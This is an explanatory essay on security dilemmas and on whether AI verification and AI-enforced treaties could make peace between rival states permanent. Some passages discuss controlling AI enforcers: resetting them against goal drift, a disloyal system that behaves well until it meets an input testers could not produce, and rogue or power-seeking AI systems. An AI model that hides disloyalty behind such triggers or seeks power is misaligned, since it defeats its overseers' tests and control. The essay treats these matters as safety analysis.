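# Could AI verification and binding commitments permanently end security dilemmas between rival states?

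## Security dilemmas, commitment problems and the time of perils

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. This can happen even between governments that only want to keep what they have. No world government exists to stop an attack or punish a broken treaty, so each state has to protect itself, and most of the means of doing so (armies, missiles, control of a border region) could also be used to attack. Some writers on the long-term future think advanced AI could change this by making it easy to check what a rival is doing and by making promises between states impossible to break. The question is whether AI verification and binding commitments could end security dilemmas for good or would only ease them for a time.

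### The security dilemma

The term "security dilemma" comes from the political scientist John Herz. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), he argued that the problem arises wherever groups live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group fears attack and gathers power to protect itself. This alarms the others, who prepare for the worst, and since no group can ever feel entirely secure, the competition has no natural stopping point. Herz wrote in the first years of the atomic bomb but thought the pattern was as old as human society.

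Two states can both prefer that neither builds a new weapon and still both build it. For example, neighbours A and B might each be deciding whether to build a long-range missile. Each prefers, in order, that neither builds it, that it builds alone, that both build, and that only the other builds. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, took this ranking from the Stag Hunt, Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together, but who get nothing if one of them runs off after a rabbit. If the four outcomes have illustrative values of 4, 3, 2 and 0, and A believes that B will hold back with probability *p*, then holding back is worth 4*p* to A and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better only when *p* is above two thirds. A government that is 60 per cent sure its neighbour will hold back therefore builds the missile, and the neighbour,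 reasoning the same way, builds one too.

A state is more likely to go without if it is more confident that its neighbour will too, or if it would lose less by being wrong. If going without while the neighbour builds were worth 1 instead of 0, A would need to be only half sure that the neighbour would also go without. Jervis thought the fear of being the only one to go without was the strongest force behind the dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions because it was an island with stable politics. Austria had strong powers on every side and could not wait, so it meddled in its neighbours' affairs.

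Now suppose that each state's preferred outcome is to build alone, worth 5. The game becomes the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which A does better by building whatever B does. Even proof that B has held back gives A no reason to do the same, because A can gain an advantage by building alone. Better information can therefore solve the first version of the problem, but on its own it does little in a single round of the second.

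### Jervis's four situations

Jervis used two variables to explain why the security dilemma is worse in some periods than in others. The first is whether attack has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own. The second is whether the weapons and plans that protect a state look different from those it would need for an attack.

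| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous; Europe before 1914 comes close | A security dilemma, but rivals' needs may be compatible; most of history |
| **The two look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning | Doubly stable |

In the top left box, a peaceful state buys the same arms as an aggressor, and its safest move in a crisis may be to strike first. When defence is stronger than attack, each addition to A's forces makes A safer by more than it endangers B. B can therefore restore its security with a smaller addition, A's reply is smaller again, and the arms race gradually stops. When offensive and defensive postures look different, a state can protect itself without alarming others, and a state that prepares to attack reveals its intentions.

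What governments believe about a technology can matter as much as what it does. Before the First World War, European leaders believed in the power of attack and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces, so the period resembles the most dangerous of Jervis's four categories. But trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defender, and Jervis thought Europe would have been doubly stable had its leaders understood their weapons.

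The second variable is less reliable than the first. Land-based nuclear missiles can both retaliate against cities and destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so owning them reveals little about a state's intentions. Jervis had more hope for the submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s, which were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets and posed no threat to other submarines. Each side could therefore build as many as it liked without the other needing to respond. But Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, reports that some scholars doubt that weapons can be sorted so neatly into offensive and defensive, or that states base their policies on such distinctions. If they are right, a state could count a rival's arsenal perfectly and still largely have to guess at the rival's purposes.

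### Why states fight when a bargain would suit both

Mutual fear explains why states arm, but it does not by itself explain why they fight, as Fearon (1995) pointed out in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should leave each better off than fighting would. In Fearon's example, two sides quarrel over $100. War costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. In general, if A would win with probability *p*, and war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. This formula assumes that neither side likes or dislikes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible.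 The puzzle is what prevents states from finding such a settlement or keeping to it.

One of Fearon's answers is private information. States know more than their rivals about their own strength and resolve, and they have reason to lie because a state that seems stronger gets better terms, so talk is a poor remedy. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian move against Serbia, but German leaders largely discounted the warnings, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Telling the truth can also weaken a state's position. Before the war of 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan might have won concessions by proving its strength, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

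Fearon acknowledged that he knew of no clear case in which leaders, seeing a rival stand firm in a crisis, concluded that they were less likely to win than they had thought. Disagreements about strength may come more from misjudgement than from secrecy. If so, disclosing military secrets would prevent fewer wars than the theory suggests.

His other main answer is the commitment problem, in which a party cannot make a believable promise because it will later gain by breaking it. Suppose A and B are arguing over a border province that yields $100 a year. Both value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, so the income stream is worth $1,000. War would cost each side $100, and the winner would keep the province for good. A has an even chance of winning today, but its chance will rise to 80 per cent next year, when its missile is ready.

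If B fights now, it can expect $400 (half of $1,000, less the cost of war). If B waits, the most A can give it this year is the full $100. From next year, A can demand so much that B is barely willing to accept rather than fight, and war will then be worth only $100 to B, or $90 in today's terms. Waiting is worth at most $190, so B attacks. An even split forever would have given each side $500, compared with $400 from war. A would gladly promise that split today, but B has no reason to believe the promise because A could demand more next year.

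These figures are invented, but they follow Fearon's model of preventive war, in which war can break out even when both states know the odds, the damage it would do and each other's motives. B fears the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, not an attack. If an inspector confirmed that the missile was on schedule, that would only confirm B's reason to strike. Fearon saw something similar in 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise would have been so clearly unenforceable that there was little point in making it. Fearon thought this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

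The model also includes a way to avoid an attack. A has a reason to give up or limit the missile if doing so removes B's motive to attack, and B can check whether a missile exists far more easily than it can check whether A will be generous later.

Surprise attack can also make peace hard to sustain, because if the gain from striking first exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, any settlement will leave at least one side tempted to attack. Fearon doubted that the gain was that large even in 1914. He found disputes over things that states cannot divide, such as a throne, a less convincing cause of war. Powell (2006) later argued that these disputes are also commitment problems.

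### Cooperation without a higher authority

States keep many promises that nobody can force them to keep, in large part because they deal with each other repeatedly. If A and B face the Prisoner's Dilemma version of the missile decision once, both build. If they face it every year, with no last year in sight, a state that builds today gains once and then loses the benefits of mutual restraint for as long as the other side answers in kind. A state that cares enough about those later years does better to hold back. Jervis added that rivals can divide one large deal into many small ones, so that each can check whether the other has done its part before taking the next step, and loses little if it has not. All this works only if the victim detects a breach and can still respond. In Fearon's counterexample, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Even if they expect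 to meet a thousand times, this deters neither of them, because whoever is shot dead cannot retaliate.

### Verification, enforcement and commitment

Suppose A and B sign a treaty banning the missile. Verification means gathering evidence on whether each is keeping the agreement, which is called monitoring, and then judging that evidence. A satellite photographs a suspicious building in A, inspectors visit it, and analysts conclude that it is a missile factory. Enforcement means acting on a known breach to leave A worse off for it or make it impossible. B might impose sanctions, build a missile of its own or bomb the factory. Commitment comes before any breach. A commitment device changes A's later options or payoffs so that its promise becomes believable, for instance by placing a component that A cannot make for itself with a neutral custodian.

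Reliable enforcement can serve as a commitment device, since a state that expects a heavy penalty has less to gain from cheating. But the threat of a penalty is also a promise, and the state that made it may be unwilling to bear the burden of carrying it out after the other state cheats.

Arms control experts noticed long ago that detecting violations does not by itself ensure compliance. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, considered the likelihood that the risk of discovery would not deter a violator unless it also feared consequences that outweighed its gains. The consequences he examined ranged from the reaction of world opinion to military measures by the injured country that went beyond restoring the balance. In 1961 he asked, "After detection—what?", and Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, still regarded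 this as the fundamental question about compliance with arms control.

Jervis argued that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a state will not later develop aggressive aims and the weapons to pursue them, because leaders cannot bind their successors. He still valued inspection because it gives states warning time. If B would learn of a rival's missile programme two years before the missile was ready, B does not need to build its own today. This benefit lasts as long as B keeps receiving the warning and can still act on it.

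### Existential catastrophe and the time of perils

How long such arrangements last matters more because humanity might not recover from the worst war. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. A plan that secured permanent peace through a worldwide tyranny nobody could ever remove might therefore itself be an existential catastrophe.

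The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now and will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many worlds acquiring the power to destroy themselves, with some learning to limit that power and surviving. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, likewise writes that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom and that the next few centuries will test humanity.

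Thorstad uses an example to show why both halves of the hypothesis matter. Suppose a person faces a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of one weekend, but will probably live a long life afterwards. The chance of surviving the weekend is 64 per cent, and the person has good reason to spend heavily on improving it. If the same daily danger lasts a whole year, the chance of survival is almost zero, whatever precautions the person takes this weekend. A fifty-year peace between nuclear rivals is like one safe day in that year, unless people use the time to make the following years safer. A permanent peace would remove one danger altogether, but others would remain. Thorstad notes that people who think existential risk is high are mostly worried about rogue AI and engineered diseases.

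Thorstad examined three arguments that the perilous period will be short and found none strong enough. He set aside a fourth, that AI might end the period by placing civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. The EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, quotes the researcher Carl Shulman in its entry on the time of perils. Shulman expects the danger to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. One reason he gives is that advanced technology could keep policies stable, with the same AI police systems enforcing treaties against wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

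## The case that AI could make peace between rivals permanent

Shulman had been writing about AI and arms control for more than a decade before he suggested that AI police might enforce treaties for billions of years. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) took up a dispute about whether governments could slow the development of software as capable as a skilled human. Some writers wanted regulation, to allow more time to make such systems safe. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat regulation, and sometimes pointed to the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman's paper was about how AI and nuclear weapons differ.

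Shulman and Armstrong (2011) thought that states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, conspicuous equipment, whereas AI research requires only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout each country. Shulman and Armstrong also thought that punishment might come too late if a state secretly started an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems and technology advances at enormous speed. That state might soon be strong enough to ignore sanctions.

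They thought that early AI systems might provide the remedy. If these systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a disaster, those powers could enforce safety rules on everyone else and take the later steps slowly. The winners of a race would then impose order on the losers instead of bargaining with them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, cites the 2009 paper for a different point, that private AI developers will find it harder to work in secret as government surveillance improves.

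### Seven reasons for expecting safety

By September 2022 Shulman was describing treaties that rivals would enforce together, in a reply to the essay *The discount rate is not zero*. The essay argues that the risk of catastrophe will never reach zero, because old threats persist, new ones keep appearing and more people gain access to dangerous technology. It estimates humanity's expected remaining time at about 8,200 years.

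The EA Forum entry on the time of perils lists Shulman's seven reasons for disagreeing. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection and sterilisation would stop biological threats. Neutral countries would survive a nuclear winter. Local manufacturing would make economies easier to rebuild, settlements in space would put some people out of reach of any one disaster, and well-behaved AI would block dangerous AI. The seventh reason was lasting treaties.

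Several of these would make a great war easier to survive but no less likely. Shulman's forecast could therefore hold even if the peace were imperfect. The claim that AI could end security dilemmas for good would fail in that case, so it has to rest almost entirely on the seventh reason.

Another commenter asked how friendly AI could fend off hostile AI 99.9 per cent of the time, and thought this danger alone might carry an extinction risk of 1 to 5 per cent per century. Shulman answered that a rogue system would be dangerous today because it would have so much room to multiply. The solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every living human, and once trustworthy ones had taken up the available energy, a newcomer would be vastly outnumbered. To prevent war between states, governments could jointly build or inspect AI systems and have them enforce binding treaties. He put the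 remaining risk at around one in a million per century, leaving aside possibilities such as divine intervention.

At that rate civilisation would last 100 million years on average. If the world had only an even chance of reaching such a state, the average would still be at least 50 million years. This is why Shulman thought his opponent needed to be more than 99 per cent sure that no safe state could be reached. It is a good reply to an estimate of 8,200 years, but an average of 50 million years is compatible with an even chance that the peace never arrives.

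Shulman also expected the world to move between unstable conditions until it reached a stable one and stayed there. If every century brings some fixed chance of reaching a stable condition, the world will almost certainly reach one eventually, but it need not be peace. Suppose that each century brought a 2 per cent chance of lasting peace and a 1 per cent chance of extinction or permanent tyranny. Whichever came first would be permanent, so the world would have a two-in-three chance of ending up at peace.

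### How an institution could outlast its founders

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman, gives the most detailed account of how a policy could last for millions of years. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Their argument is about what such AI would make possible, and they say little about whether people would choose it. One of their examples is an institution that enforces a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

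Such an institution would first have to preserve what the ban means. A written treaty leaves out most of what its drafters thought, and later readers can't ask them about technologies they never imagined, just as nobody can now ask the writers of the Bible. The founders could spend a long time discussing hard cases with an AI system until it understood what they wanted, and then store it. When somebody invents a new weapon centuries later, the institution could start up an unaltered copy and ask whether the ban covers it.

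Keeping that copy intact is the easy part. If each copy of a record independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, following the majority of three copies cuts the chance of an error to about 3 in 10,000. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000, and each further pair cuts it by another factor of about thirty. Repeating each part of a calculation on separate machines works in much the same way. The number of steps grows from *w* to something proportional to *w* log *w*, which is practical even when *w* is huge. The institution would also spread the copies around the world, because an earthquake could destroy every copy in one building.

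The institution would then need staff. Regimes have often fallen because soldiers joined a coup, or changed course because a leader died and the successor wanted different policies. AI systems do not age, and they would have no reason to rebel if they shared the institution's aims. Current methods cannot guarantee that an AI system has the aims its makers intended (the alignment problem). Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the institution would face an easier version of this problem, partly because its AI systems would need only human-level ability. The institution could also forbid competing systems, so its own could be slow and expensive to check. And a system enforcing a weapons ban could disagree with the institution's founders about marginal cases as long as it stopped every flagrant breach.

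An AI inspector has to learn about the world to do its job, and learning could gradually change its aims even if every stored copy remained perfect. After each short task, the institution could reset the inspector to a tested state. Inspectors that needed years of experience would work under supervisors that had learned less, and whose aims had therefore had fewer chances to change. Before a grave decision, the institution would start several fresh copies, give each the evidence in a different order, and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

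Majority voting among these copies would remove random drift, but it would not help if all of them found the same bad argument convincing. The 2023 Forethought report suggests that an institution sufficiently worried about drift could keep its systems away from troublesome arguments, or halt philosophy and technological progress altogether. These measures might well work, but few governments would sign a peace treaty that required them.

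Testing could also miss a disloyal system that behaves perfectly until it sees something its testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. These can be practically impossible to find, but anyone can check them by multiplying. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest closely supervising a system whenever it meets something so clearly unprecedented. They also hope that tools for reading a system's internal computations will reveal disloyalty directly, and think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for such tools could eventually have them.

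### Defence against disasters and enemies

Natural disasters would pose little threat to this institution. The report cites Ord's estimate that they carry about a 1 in 10,000 risk of existential catastrophe this century, and machines would be harder to destroy than people. Machines cannot catch diseases, and with nuclear power or stored fuel they could keep running while volcanic dust blocked the sun.

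Human enemies are more of a problem. The institution would have to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a power as strong as itself or leaving for parts of space beyond its control. To show that it could afford this, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme case in which a separate AI system watches each person all the time. In 2022, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips cost about $10 an hour to rent and could probably perform at least as many operations per second as a human brain. That comes to about $88,000 a year per person. But the price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and two decades at the slowest rate would cut that to about $2,400. The three doubt that a stable institution would need such intrusive surveillance. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do more damage in a world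 with centralised power.

All of this depends on who supports the institution. According to the report, it could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. The argument about human enemies rests on the stronger assumption that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. That would make it a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.

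Herz traced the security dilemma to groups having no higher authority over them, so a singleton would certainly end it by putting both rivals under a power stronger than either. Most of the difficulty would be in getting the rivals to create it, and the report's argument about enemies starts after they have done so.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise that agreement would be a much larger obstacle than cost, but they speculate that AI could help with agreement too. States that disagree could jointly design an AI system to pursue a compromise and give it enough military power to enforce that compromise later, which would solve their commitment problem. The states would not have to commit forever at the start, because an institution built to last a few decades could use that time to make itself last a few centuries.

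Leaders might also have a selfish reason to begin. If AI speeds up the social and technical changes that lead to wars, far more wars could occur within a single lifetime, and even a ruler who only wanted to stay in power until dying of old age might need an unusually stable world.

### Peace between states that stay separate

The philosopher William MacAskill applies the same ideas to rivals that keep their own governments. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) starts with a dominant power that wants to preserve a constitution. The power trains an AGI to enforce the text, gives it authority over the army and police, and stores copies of it in several places. It periodically reloads the original AGI to check that the working systems have kept their goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant.

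MacAskill argues that two countries could do much the same with a treaty, without either having to dominate the other. They would need a verifiable agreement that *all* the military and police AI systems and robots in both countries would act in line with the treaty. In the border province example, A could not promise to stop making demands once its missile was ready. If A's own forces would refuse to break the settlement, and B could check this before the missile was finished, B would have no reason to attack.

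MacAskill thinks such checks will be possible, at least in principle, once researchers understand the numbers that make up a trained AI system well enough to predict what it will do. But checking all of A's systems is a very demanding condition, because B could examine every system A presented and still miss a factory making drones without the same constraints. Shulman said in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours that AI forces able to refuse illegal orders would also have to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them.

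MacAskill mentions that a strong advantage for defence could also preserve a balance of power indefinitely. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, builds a strategy on this idea in *Coercive Cooperation*. He argues that advanced AI could design and produce defensive systems on an unprecedented scale and run inspections that distinguish defensive forces from offensive ones. In Jervis's terms, the world would move from the most dangerous of the four situations to the safest. Great powers would keep their independence, and none would have to trust the others' intentions as long as it could see that their forces were built for defence.

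Drexler does not describe these defences in detail. He expects real ones to be as complicated as any other large social and technical system, and relies on what he calls a truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." In his example, even if nobody could stop an engineered pandemic after it began, AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the pathogen. This argument depends heavily on the AI being "properly positioned". To have every laboratory in A watched, A would have to let somebody into all of them, and states have always resisted that kind of access.

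According to Drexler, leaders race for superiority largely because they dismiss mutual defence as technically impossible. He would redirect the arms race rather than try to stop it, giving weapons makers and intelligence agencies even more work building defences and ways to verify them. The first state to see that mutual defence was possible could press its rival to join, relying less on threats than on warnings that an uncontrolled race might destroy them both. Drexler adds that a rival that understood the offer and still refused might be revealing hostile intentions. It might also just doubt the inspections, and the two kinds of refusal could be hard to tell apart.

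In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman described a more familiar way to begin, in which rivals might agree to slow down dangerous AI development. If experiments showed an AI system planning to seize power, each government would have more reason to be careful and to expect the other to be careful too. They could then make their work more transparent to each other and reciprocate step by step. He worried that once the precautions began to work and the risk seemed to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, people would round it down to zero and go back to what they were doing. People might become complacent in the same way about a peace treaty that had prevented war for two hundred years.

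### The argument in six premises

These writers do not present a single joint argument, but their views fit together into one:

1. Each state can detect a serious breach while there is still time to respond.
2. It can do this without learning secrets that would help it attack.
3. The treaty binds later governments, including any that would gain by breaking it.
4. The AI systems that verify and enforce the treaty stay honest.
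5. No state or group can become strong enough to break free of it.
6. The risk that remains is tiny, even over very long periods.

If all six are true, and stay true, security dilemmas between the states involved are over.

The arguments for the claim about detection are fairly general. Drexler infers it from the enormous range of things advanced AI will be able to do, and MacAskill from expected progress in understanding AI systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman defend it only for an institution that already dominates the world and can put its monitors wherever it likes. The strongest objection, from Shulman's own work with Armstrong, is that computers and researchers are much easier to hide than a uranium plant. Shulman's list of seven reasons includes cheap detection everywhere, but only of biological threats.

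Secrecy gets the least attention. MacAskill's discussion of treaties assumes that the two sides can inspect each other's military AI without revealing how to defeat it. A dominant institution wouldn't have this problem because it would have no equal to hide from. Drexler addresses the problem by proposing "structured transparency", in which the parties decide in advance what an inspector can see and what stays hidden. He also points out that uncertainty sometimes makes relations more stable. Forethought's 2026 sketches of coordination tools include confidential monitoring and cheap arbitration. For instance, an AI verifier might examine one state's secret records and tell its rival only whether that state was keeping the treaty, while an AI arbitrator settled minor disputes before they grew. These tools are still only sketches, well short of a system that two hostile armies would accept.

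MacAskill and the 2023 Forethought report both argue that treaties could bind later governments if the commitments were built into the machines needed to carry out a breach. Drexler relies less on such built-in commitments. If defence is strong enough, a later government with aggressive aims could not act on them quickly, although it could still start building offensive weapons.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman spend most of their effort arguing that the AI systems could stay honest, but they are less sure of this than of their arguments about storing information and preventing disruption, which they consider solid. They know of no credible objection to complete stability on alignment and drift, but they cannot rule out every source of change. They also address a simpler problem than rivals would face, because a single institution only has to know that its systems are loyal to it. A and B would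 each have to be satisfied that the verifier was not secretly loyal to the other. Shulman proposes that the two states build or inspect it together.

Whether anyone could break free depends heavily on who holds power at the start. The 2023 report assumes a dominant institution, while Drexler argues that strong defences would make dominance unnecessary. Shulman's point about numbers is persuasive when a lone rogue system faces a world of trustworthy ones, but much less so when a great power already owns half of the machines.

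Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, and on a more cautious reading of their arguments they put the chance at 20 per cent or more. These estimates concern whether such a society could exist. Shulman's figure of one in a million per century for the remaining risk applies to a world that has already reached safety, so it is not evidence for the other premises. He did put the chance of reaching safety above one half, but he did not say how much of that came from treaties between equals and how much from one side winning.

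## The opposing views: rivalry persists, or only force can end it

Two groups of writers doubt that rival states could reach a permanent peace through treaties, however good the technology. The first group, sceptics of arms control, think hostile governments will refuse any treaty that seriously limits them, or will sign it and then cheat or leave. The second group think lasting order is possible but expect it to depend mainly on a single dominant power or on mutual threats, with verification helping to support it.

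### No enforcer and a right to leave

Like Herz, most analysts of war start from the lack of any authority above the state, as Jervis notes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*. This assumption is central to realism, which explains world politics by states' competition for power and security. In the realist view, a treaty may provide for inspectors, but only the signatories can punish a breach, and each of them can still withdraw. Arms treaties often explicitly allow withdrawal. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, let either side withdraw on six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002.

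This right to leave may be a bigger problem for a permanent peace than cheating. Better monitoring can expose a secret factory, but it can't stop a state from giving notice and rearming openly. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, finds the same weakness in collective security, where each member promises to defend all the others. As long as members keep their sovereignty, the system has no right to stop one of them from seceding and arming for aggression. Disarming everyone first would not solve this, because a disarmed state can rearm.

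MacAskill's proposal is meant for this case, since A could not rearm against B if A's own forces refused to take part. But it makes agreement harder to reach in the first place. A government that joins an ordinary treaty risks a few bad years before it can leave. If it can never leave, its future depends on the terms, the trustworthiness of the machines and circumstances that nobody can foresee. A more reliable commitment therefore gives each government more reason to hold out for better terms or refuse altogether.

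### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control fails for a more basic reason. States arm because they have political quarrels, often centuries old. A state in a serious quarrel will not give up the weapons it thinks it needs to win. Once the quarrel ends, both sides lose interest in the weapons, and a treaty records cuts they would have made anyway. Arms control is therefore "either impossible or unimportant", a phrase Payne (2020) quotes in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, a tribute to Gray. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) quotes a shorter version, "arms control works best when least needed."

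Gray drew his evidence from the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and from the American–Soviet talks on long-range nuclear weapons. Payne adds that Washington largely failed to move Moscow towards the kind of nuclear forces it considered stable until the Soviet Union collapsed, which had little to do with arms control. In Payne's account, Washington failed again when relations soured.

Gray also argued against the idea that the Soviet Union was mainly reacting to American weapons. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, came to a similar view in 1979: "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build." If they were right, the Cold War arms race was only partly a security dilemma, and better inspection alone would not have ended it.

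The paradox is less convincing when enemies have some interests in common. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about almost everything in Europe, yet neither wanted to start a nuclear war by mistake. In 1961 Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for. An agreement between enemies can do all of this without settling their dispute.

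*The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, counters that restraint can itself create or strengthen good relations. The historical pattern does little to settle the disagreement, because treaties and better relations would tend to coincide whether better relations led to the treaties, as Gray believed, or each contributed to the other.

### Who cheats and who complies

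The National Institute for Public Policy, a research institute in Virginia that Payne co-founded, has recently revived Gray's case. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, complains that Americans wrongly assume their opponents share their goals. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, makes the argument at greater length and lists five beliefs that she considers false:

- Economic liberalisation leads to peace.
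- Arms control talks improve political relations by themselves.
- American weapons drive rivals' build-ups, so American restraint will stop them.
- Adversaries reason as Washington does.
- States that sign treaties will comply, or others can press them to.

According to Dodge, democracies keep their treaties, while autocracies ignore them when they become inconvenient. Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles from the day it signed, and Moscow greatly enlarged its nuclear arsenal after the agreements of 1972. The United States stopped nuclear testing in the 1990s and has not resumed, although its Senate rejected the test ban treaty. Dodge thinks elected leaders are slow to expose cheating because they would have to tell voters that the country had become less safe. She concludes that the United States would probably be more secure without the kind of treaties it has usually signed.

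Some of her history is unreliable. For instance, she says Germany exceeded the limits of the Washington naval agreements, which it never signed. But her point about elected leaders is good, and it raises a problem for any system in which politicians decide whether a breach has occurred. Dodge wants Congress to insist on a list of penalties before a treaty takes effect. An AI verifier that published its findings and triggered penalties automatically would go further in the same direction, so her complaints about enforcement partly support the system that Shulman and MacAskill have in mind. Her other claim, that hostile states will not agree to limits on anything they really need, applies to that system as much as to any other treaty.

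### How doubt can make agreement possible

If Gray were entirely right, enemies would almost never sign anything important. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, making them slightly more common than wars between states. The winners of a war imposed some of them, and the total does not show how many did any good. Vaynman leaves that question aside and argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval makes a rival harder to judge.

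One of Vaynman's examples is the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. At a meeting with President Reagan that September, his advisers argued about how much verification the treaty needed, because they could not tell whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had also been unsure about Reagan, whose position at home had weakened after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. She thinks these doubts probably helped the two sides reach the agreement, which they signed in December.

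Invented figures can illustrate how this could work. Suppose A values an unrestrained arms race at 0. Informal restraint is worth 10 to A if B honours it and −20 if B cheats. For a treaty with light monitoring, the corresponding values are 8 and −8, because A pays for the monitoring but gets some warning. With intrusive monitoring they are 4 and −1, because A exposes more of its secrets but can catch cheating early.

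| Chance that B would cheat | Informal restraint | Light monitoring | Intrusive monitoring | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.5 | Informal restraint |
| 30% | 1.0 | 3.2 | 2.5 | Lightly monitored treaty |
| 70% | −11.0 | −3.2 | 0.5 | Intrusively monitored treaty |
| 90% | −17.0 | −6.4 | −0.5 | No agreement |

If A trusts B but a change of government raises the chance that B will cheat from 10 to 30 per cent, A will want a formal treaty. Vaynman calls this hedging. If A expects B to cheat but an upheaval lowers the chance from 90 to 70 per cent, a treaty becomes worth trying, but only with intrusive monitoring. She calls this risking. If B's new leader then turns out to be as hostile as the last, A's estimate returns to 90 per cent and the treaty is no longer worth having.

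Less burdensome monitoring would make agreement possible in worse conditions. If AI reduced the burden of intrusive monitoring by one point, the treaty would be worth 0.5 to A even at 90 per cent. This may be the best answer to Gray, since it makes a treaty less burdensome without assuming that hostility declines. But B has to sign as well, and if B intends to cheat, good monitoring is a reason to refuse.

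### One power at the top

Writers in the second group would end the rivalry by making one power supreme. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) imagines a world order with a single agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its territory, including taxes and the allocation of land. This agency could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that people hardly noticed in daily life.

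Bostrom thinks a singleton could stop arms races that independent states might never stop. It might also last forever if surveillance and other security technology let it suppress every internal challenge, which would be dangerous if it governed badly. When a country is badly governed today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and reformers can point to better places. A singleton would have no neighbours to provide these checks. Bostrom nevertheless thinks humanity or its successors will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because political units have grown larger throughout history.

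Wendt goes further and argues that a world state is inevitable, perhaps within 100 to 200 years. He defines a world state as a worldwide monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He argues that two forces push towards it. Competition between states makes weapons, and therefore war, more destructive. People and groups also want others to recognise them as equals with rights, and they will fight for this.

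In his account, the world passes through five stages. States begin with no rights against each other, then accept each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. Next they give up war, and after that they promise to defend one another. Finally, they surrender the right to use force unilaterally. The great powers hold out longest, until weaker states and groups have weapons destructive enough to threaten them.

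Wendt recognises that fear of war would not be enough to make states give up sovereignty. Nuclear deterrence may make a stand-off more attractive, as it did in the Cold War. The idea that frightened people will submit to a common power, which goes back to Hobbes, is also circular. They can trust the power to protect them only after it exists, so they may never create it. Wendt relies on the desire for recognition to solve this problem. A jointly built AI enforcer might offer another solution, if the states could inspect it before they armed it.

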